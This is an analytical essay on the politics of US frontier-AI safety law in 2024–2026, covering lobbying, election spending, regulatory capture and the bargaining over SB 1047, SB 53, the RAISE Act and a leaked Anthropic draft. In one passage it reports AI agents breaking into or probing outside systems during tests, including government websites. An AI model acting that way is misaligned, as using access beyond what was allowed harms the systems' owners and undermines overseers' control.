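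- a federal floor that leaves states free to go further.

The letter mentions child safety and whistleblower protection only as further measures that deserve attention, and it contains no requests about jobs. No trade union signed it. A coalition this broad probably had to leave out much of what its members care about most.

### Whether safety rules protect the biggest companies

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the common argument that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture, because they need technical expertise and the dominant companies supply it. Fixed costs are also a heavier burden for smaller companies. If a licence application cost $10 million, an invented figure, it would take 0.05% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $50 million.

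Supporters of regulation reply that the laws exempt small companies from the heavier duties, and that training already costs far more than compliance. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the argument about shutting out newcomers did not apply to an industry where one training run can cost a billion dollars. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $111 million, so the $10 million licence would add 9% to the cost.

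That reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, an equally capable model would cost about $18 million to train a year later, and the same licence would add more than half to that cost. The charge is therefore serious against a licensing law that covers efficient models from small developers, but weak against SB 53, which doesn't require a company with $50 million in revenue to write a framework.

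Established companies may still gain from a mild law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have to change little while their competitors would have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. That does not prove regulatory capture, since making a careless competitor publish a safety framework may also be good for the public.

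People who allege regulatory capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The Leading the Future campaign warns against protecting large developers, but one of its major donors is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is among the largest.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups that could lose work to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, might try to influence a central AI regulator. For instance, a legal association could ask the regulator to block software that drafts wills and call the request a safety measure. Limiting the regulator's powers to catastrophic risk would make this much harder.

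### How lawmakers' interests conflict

Members of the same party often disagree about AI. President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues. Yet Republican-governed Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. Safety bills divide Republicans who want to help American companies beat China from those who distrust large technology companies.

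Democrats are more willing to regulate but disagree about what they would concede to get a federal law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the California senator asked for binding rules but opposed any that would "lock in monopolies" or "bypass important state laws". Many of the companies are in his state, and a federal override would undo its legislators' work. A Democrat from a state without an AI law gives up less by accepting an override.

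Governors also have different incentives from legislators, who get credit for writing strict bills. A governor has to answer for the state's whole economy and may hope for national office. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed more than 30 bills on AI, children's online safety and data centres. He also vetoed several that unions supported, including one that would have restricted replacing mental health workers with AI, according to Lau and colleagues.

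Congress divides AI legislation among its committees. In June, the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, approved a bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Both proposals overlap with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. Splitting such a draft lets each committee handle the part it knows best, but Congress could then pass the popular part, such as a testing centre, without the duties on companies.

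A bill that clears committee also needs the majority's leaders to schedule a House vote, and they have little reason to schedule one that would divide their own party. This may help explain why none of the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, the House passed a bill on what data centres pay for electricity. Voters see their electricity costs every month, but they wouldn't notice a disaster that a safety framework had prevented.

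### Lobbying, advice and ready-made text

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying every quarter. The leading developers' totals for the first half of 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report:

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
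| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

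These figures are a poor measure of influence over safety law. A company reports one total for all its federal lobbying, which doesn't show how much of Meta's $5.9 million concerned frontier models rather than children's use of social media. The reports also leave out state lobbying and campaign money. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is more than ten times what it reported for lobbying in half a year.

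Wei and colleagues studied less visible kinds of influence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in ten, and selective control of information in nine.

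Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

The sample was small, partly drawn from the researchers' contacts, and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how many experts considered a method important, not how well it works. They are also nearly three years old. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel, and since then donations have paid for more than $70 million of campaign spending. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which counts 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. That count is mostly evidence about the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, what the industry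 did, and cannot show that the public ended up worse off.

Well-staffed companies seem less likely to capture regulators through public comments on proposed rules than the earlier discussion might suggest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and legal sources. But citing evidence doesn't mean a comment will influence the rule. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

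Companies may have more influence before an agency or legislature publishes anything. Legislators have small staffs, and a lobbyist who brings a finished clause saves them days of work. Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's blueprint offered Congress a starting point. Advocates do the same; Lifland and colleagues, for example, advised a co-sponsor of SB 27. A legislator may rewrite the duties in a draft but keep its definitions, which determine whom the duties cover.

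Experts can also shape a bill by steering the debate toward technical details, which they know better than legislators do. The former staffer compared debating AI companies on these details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The expertise is often real, and the staffer thought that having more of it in Congress made extreme regulation less likely. Legislators could benefit from it with less risk by publishing who supplied each draft clause and asking an expert without industry ties to review it.

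### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and, with its affiliates, raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to NOTUS (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

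Gage puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Stan cites another tracker's total of $79 million. Either total is large for a subject that few candidates had discussed two years earlier. The safety side spent more than industry, which Olson's theory would not predict, but it also had a few very large donors.

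The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of their primary spending, according to Sledge. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, with $19 million of it supporting Bores, probably because it included more groups. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its target, but the winner, Micah Lasher, did not oppose regulation either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told both sides: "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

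The network's warning to other legislators may matter more than that one seat. A member of Congress who sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising may decide not to sponsor a safety bill. The threat has to look credible to work, so campaign groups like to publicize high success rates.

Such win rates can mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied, reported winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

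Leading the Future's record in November was worse. It won mostly in safe seats and lost all three competitive races that Gage lists, including a Senate race in South Carolina. The candidates it backed in those three races were all Republicans, in a year when Democrats won easily. Public First's Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, although the same network supported both. The populist groups defeated all 11 of their targets, but most of those were also Republicans. The results are therefore much better evidence of the parties' popularity than of the power of AI money.

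### After the incidents and the election

By the autumn of 2026, many politicians and executives had changed their positions on AI safety. Over the summer and in September, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites, according to Lau and colleagues. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

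The incidents made it harder to argue that loss of control was a distant problem. They also weakened the case for relying on companies' own disclosures, since Lau and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests. Trump called the warnings a hoax but signed the White House Accord later the same month, although he still preferred voluntary promises. In September Schiff thought independent monitors inside companies were among the most promising ideas, and by December he was proposing a licence for every advanced model.

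The November election then gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's campaign groups less, and thinks a law stricter than the FRONTIER Act could pass within months (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). The morning after the vote, he estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. On those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted. Getting President Trump to sign a bill is therefore still much easier than overriding his veto, which gives companies with access to the White House considerable leverage over the text.

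Voters may push the new majority towards other priorities. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two subjects, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests. Opposition to data centres was much clearer, with voters going against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A sponsor could win more voters' support by combining safety rules with limits on data centres in one bill, but this would also give chip makers, cloud companies and builders a reason to fight safety rules that would otherwise hardly affect them.

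## How bargaining changed the text of the bills

California publishes each version of a bill and the committee analyses of it, and several of the companies' letters to legislators are also public, so anyone can compare a group's requests with the next version of the bill. A match doesn't prove that the request caused the change. Several groups may have wanted the same change, the sponsor may have had a separate reason for making it, or the governor may have insisted on it.

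### SB 1047 before the companies' letters

In March 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it, and certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't rule this out had to take more precautions and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

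The March text also covered models likely to perform about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By June, legislators had dropped this performance test and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) used the cost test to reassure start-ups that the bill would not burden them. The performance test might well have covered efficient models such as the Claude models of 2026 that were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

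The same Assembly committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (who later introduced AB 1), made the bill stricter in other ways. It removed the lighter treatment for models that developers had certified as safe. It also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. The company did not want the state to judge the content of safety plans before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, a developer would have to publish a plan, follow it and describe it truthfully. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

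Anthropic argued in its letter that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong thing. Anthropic's own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The company also argued that a developer should share liability for a terrorist attack because it can train its model to refuse, unlike a laptop maker, which should not be liable because it has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product.

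Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. They met some of the requests and ignored others:

| Anthropic's request | Result in the amended bill |
|---|---|
| Punish companies before any harm only for dishonesty, having no plan, not following it, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly: fines required harm or an imminent risk, but a court could still order a company to comply earlier |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Partly: an existing agency took over its main powers |
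| Make the quality of a safety plan relevant to "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for models and computing power | Yes |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Mostly: the bill used $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports | No |
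| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | No, though their own duties became lighter |
| Remove a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No |

In a second letter, to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain. Wiener had made many of the changes Anthropic requested and received a cautious endorsement, although Anthropic had promised its support only if he made all of them.

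The amendments also have explanations that don't involve Anthropic. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, credits discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers. He says "reasonable care", which replaced "reasonable assurance", is the most common wording in existing liability law. Both start-ups and larger companies had objected to the pricing rule. Another amendment let developers record their specific tests before release instead of before training. This was sensible because nobody can list every useful test months in advance. In these cases the critics seem to have persuaded Wiener by pointing out real flaws.

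The reason for removing the Frontier Model Division is less clear. Calvin attributes it to worries about institutional overhead, but the bill kept a separate Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, so the change can't have saved much overhead. Anthropic had feared that a new division with a vague mandate might act on a political agenda, and moving its powers to an established agency only partly addressed that fear.

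Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. The bill already excused harm from publicly available information, and the amendment limited this to information an ordinary person could find. Harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would therefore not be excused. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that both chambers passed in late August, also moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026. But developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release and only had to hire an auditor every year.

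Other critics objected to the bill more broadly. On 2 August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". A sponsor can make specific amendments in exchange for conditional support, but opponents who reject the whole approach offer nothing in return, which may be one reason the amended bill reflected so much of Anthropic's list.

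### The veto and its reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

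Newsom was right that SB 1047 missed smaller models, although the March version would have covered at least the general-purpose ones that performed well enough. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from its main duties. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly to protect the public from smaller models, he should have disliked SB 53 even more.

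Newsom's demand for evidence fits his later conduct better, since he commissioned an expert report and then signed a bill that drew on it. Concern for the industry could also explain the veto. He noted early in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. Both considerations may well have influenced him, and the public documents cannot show which mattered more. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations".

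### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom chose three people to lead the expert group: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047's shutdown clause. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Its main historical example was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The experts wanted AI developers to disclose what they learned about their models' risks, and outsiders to check them. Developers would have to report incidents, while users could report them voluntarily. The experts also suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who reported a danger in good faith, even if the company had broken no law.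 They advised legislators to focus on the risk a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

By then the state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but the bill was still mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety duties after the report came out. According to a release on the California State Senate website, he wanted to turn the developers' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field.

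In July 2025, Bauer-Kahan's committee amended SB 53 to require developers to hire independent auditors, who would assess each year whether the developers had followed their own safety plans (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The committee cited the expert report's support for outside evaluation. It delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow.

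The audits were gone by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), puts them at the top of a list of changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list include the following:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
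- Some incidents, such as the theft of model weights, became reportable only if somebody was hurt.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, only to send the state confidential summaries.

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for these edits. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener talked with the trade group TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions".

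The audits were most likely dropped because of industry opposition, but Wiener may also have feared a second veto. He had already lost one bill with compulsory audits, and the governor's office took part in the talks. Expert advice cannot explain the change, since Newsom's own experts favoured outside evaluation. A shortage of auditors doesn't explain it well either, because the committee had allowed more than four years to train them.

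Simple industry influence explains the higher revenue threshold much less well. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers could build powerful models, and they quoted the governor's experts in support. Large companies have an interest in rules that also bind their smaller rivals. Raising the threshold did the opposite of what the associations had asked for, so legislators more likely did it to protect smaller developers.

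The associations also failed to get a 60-day period in which companies could correct a violation without a penalty, and failed to have the special whistleblower rules removed. Two of the late changes made the bill stricter. At a hearing, Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener why a catastrophe had to involve more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final text lowered the number to 50. It also added an express duty to comply with the published framework.

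### How much of SB 53 came from Anthropic?

SB 53 came closer to what Anthropic had asked for in its July 2024 letter than the amended SB 1047 had. It gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, puts no duties on cloud providers and leaves contractors out of its whistleblower rules. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic had wanted a similar exclusion for military and intelligence operations. Most importantly, each company writes its own plan, and the state mainly enforces honesty and compliance with that plan. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it would formalise what many frontier developers already did.

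But SB 53 lacks the liability clause, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal" in its August 2024 letter. Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval, so it also wanted "harder incentives". SB 53 only partly deals with this problem, because it sets no minimum standard for the safety plan.

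Anthropic seems to have got most of the lighter duties it requested, but not the tougher liability clause it had offered in exchange. If it had controlled the text and still wanted that clause, it would presumably have kept it. Many in industry supported the changes that made the law lighter, while the liability clause would have had many opponents.

### New York after California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Hochul did not sign it until December, by which time California's law was on the books. Comparisons by Gluck and the Future of Privacy Forum show how the text changed:

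| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | After the governor's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release at "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Size of the harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries | 50 |
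| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts only if it was foreseeable and preventable and the developer played a substantial part | No such limits, but a developer may argue that someone else caused the harm |
| Transparency reports | None | Required before each release |
| Detailed rules | No rulemaking power | The Department of Financial Services can write them |

Hochul, who asked for the changes, had complained that the original was not specific enough. That is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable risk", but it doesn't explain why the fines fell from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are specific. A wish to match California explains the changes to both the ban and the fines. It also explains the lower casualty threshold and the new transparency reports, which made the act stricter. National companies had good reason to want matching laws, and so did Hochul, who worried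 about driving business to another state.

Hochul's version still differs from California's SB 53. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and its rulemaking power and ownership disclosures go beyond the California law. The final text looks like a compromise in which legislators gave up the ban and the high fines but kept or gained several ways for the state to obtain information.

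When New York amended the RAISE Act to match California's law, it also adopted the results of California's bargaining. The June version of the act required companies to report the theft of model weights if it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, a limit that California had added without explanation on 5 September 2025. An advocate quoted by the San Francisco Public Press had criticised California's edit and praised New York for avoiding the same loophole, but New York adopted the limit within months. A lobbyist who wins a clause in the first state to legislate may therefore not have to fight for it again in the next.

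### Why Illinois kept its audits

Illinois enacted a duty much like the one California had removed, and its audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. The content of the duty therefore can't explain why it survived in only one of the two states. The AI agents' break-ins of 2026 don't explain it well either, because many of them came to light after Governor Pritzker signed the law on 6 July.

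The order of the laws may have helped, because developers already had to write frameworks for California and New York, so the audit was the main new cost in Illinois. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a company just above the $500 million threshold 0.4% of a year's revenue, and one with $20 billion in revenue 0.01%. Fighting the requirement would hardly have been worth a large company's effort, especially as the developer chooses the auditor and publishes only a summary of the report.

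Companies may also have expected Congress to intervene before 2028, which would have made it easier to accept a state duty that might never take effect. The draft Great American AI Act, which would have displaced the Illinois audits, came out in June, before Pritzker signed SB 315.

The governors' positions also differed. Newsom had vetoed one bill with audits, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after securing changes. In Illinois, Pritzker could have used an amendatory veto to send SB 315 back with specific recommendations, but he signed it instead. In all three states, the final text was no stricter than the governor would accept, though this is only an inference from the outcomes and does not explain why Pritzker was willing to accept audits. Most likely, several of these factors mattered, and the audits survived partly because they were mild.

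### A company writes its own bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and had been circulating in Congress.

The draft would require independent evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. But Hashim explains that the evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or minimum standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they would register with the Commerce Department and that a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Evidence from Gujarat's factories, where even certified auditors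 often filed false reports, supports him.

The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority. It would need an order from a federal judge, and it would have to present its own detailed case for one, whatever an evaluator had already found. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The expected harm would also have to exceed the threshold in California's law.

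The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This would end even the deference on technical facts that courts still give agencies after *Loper Bright*. If the department's biologists concluded that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company's biologists disagreed, a judge with no scientific training would have to choose between them without giving the government's experts extra weight.

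The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry". His objection is fair but perhaps a little overstated. The department would already have had to prove an imminent catastrophe, so the judge would hardly overlook the danger. The instruction to consider the harm of blocking would matter most in a close case, where it could lead the judge to decide for the company.

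Under the draft, no agency could ever set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not those on child safety or civil rights, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of the audit nonprofit AVERI replied that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

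Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although he thinks it has better provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research. The draft is also in tension with Anthropic's earlier statements. In August 2024 Anthropic thought that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The draft, which leaked just over two years later, gave nobody the power to write such rules. A month before the leak, Dario Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems.

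Anthropic's 2024 letters contain the best defence of the draft. In them, the company argued that officials could easily prescribe the wrong precautions, and that an agency with wide discretion could use that discretion for political ends. The second worry looks more serious now, because in June 2026 the government barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. But there are narrower ways to limit abuse, such as the prompt hearings and expiry dates in the July FRONTIER Act.

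Less than a week after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He was much vaguer about the other criticisms, including those about the evaluators and the courts, suggesting only that future policy proposals would address some of them. The critics got this response so quickly because they could read the draft. Opponents of California's edits of 5 September 2025 had about as long before the legislature's final votes, but they couldn't find out whom to argue with.

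### Influence, persuasion or the governor's choice?

| Clause | What happened to it | Who wanted this | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: "reasonable assurance" of safety | Softened to "reasonable care" | Critics including Anthropic | Courts already know the phrase |
| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division | Removed, with its main powers moved to another agency | Anthropic and others | Worries about overhead |
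| SB 1047: checks on cloud customers | Kept until the veto; absent from SB 53 | Anthropic had asked for removal | SB 53 focused on developers' transparency |
| SB 53: independent audits | Proposed in July 2025, removed by September | Opponents the record doesn't name | Fear of a second veto |
| SB 53: fines of up to $10 million | Softened to $1 million | Opponents the record doesn't name | Fear of a second veto |
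| SB 53: catastrophe means over 100 casualties | Tightened to over 50 | Bauer-Kahan questioned the number | None needed |
| RAISE Act: ban at "unreasonable risk" | Removed | Governor Hochul | Vague wording; a wish to match California |
| RAISE Act: 72-hour incident reports | Kept | Not clear | A trade for the lost ban |
| SB 315: yearly audits | Kept | Not clear | A mild duty; a willing governor |
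| Anthropic's draft: override of state laws | Company promised to revise it | Safety advocates | None needed |

The removal of California's audits comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The governor's experts had recommended outside evaluation, and their advice provides an independent, if disputable, account of what the public interest required. The bill then departed from that advice, and the committee acknowledged that the changes were meant to satisfy opponents. However, the record lacks evidence that particular companies asked for and got either the deletion or the lower fines.

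Most of SB 1047's August amendments look more like persuasion. Anthropic gave its reasons in a letter that is now public, and several of them were good. Wiener also turned down requests that would have weakened the bill further. A company can benefit from a change that also improves the law, and legislators would have lost useful advice if they had refused to listen to people who had tried to run a safety policy.

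The governors seem to have had more effect on the bills than any company's letter. After both chambers of each state's legislature had approved the bills, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul removed the ban from New York's bill. Companies may have influenced the governors, but there is far less public record of those conversations than of the committee stage. Industry pressure probably explains much of the general move from bans and new agencies to published plans, but its role in many individual edits is uncertain. Wiener's office could have settled some of these questions by recording who asked for each change on 5 September.
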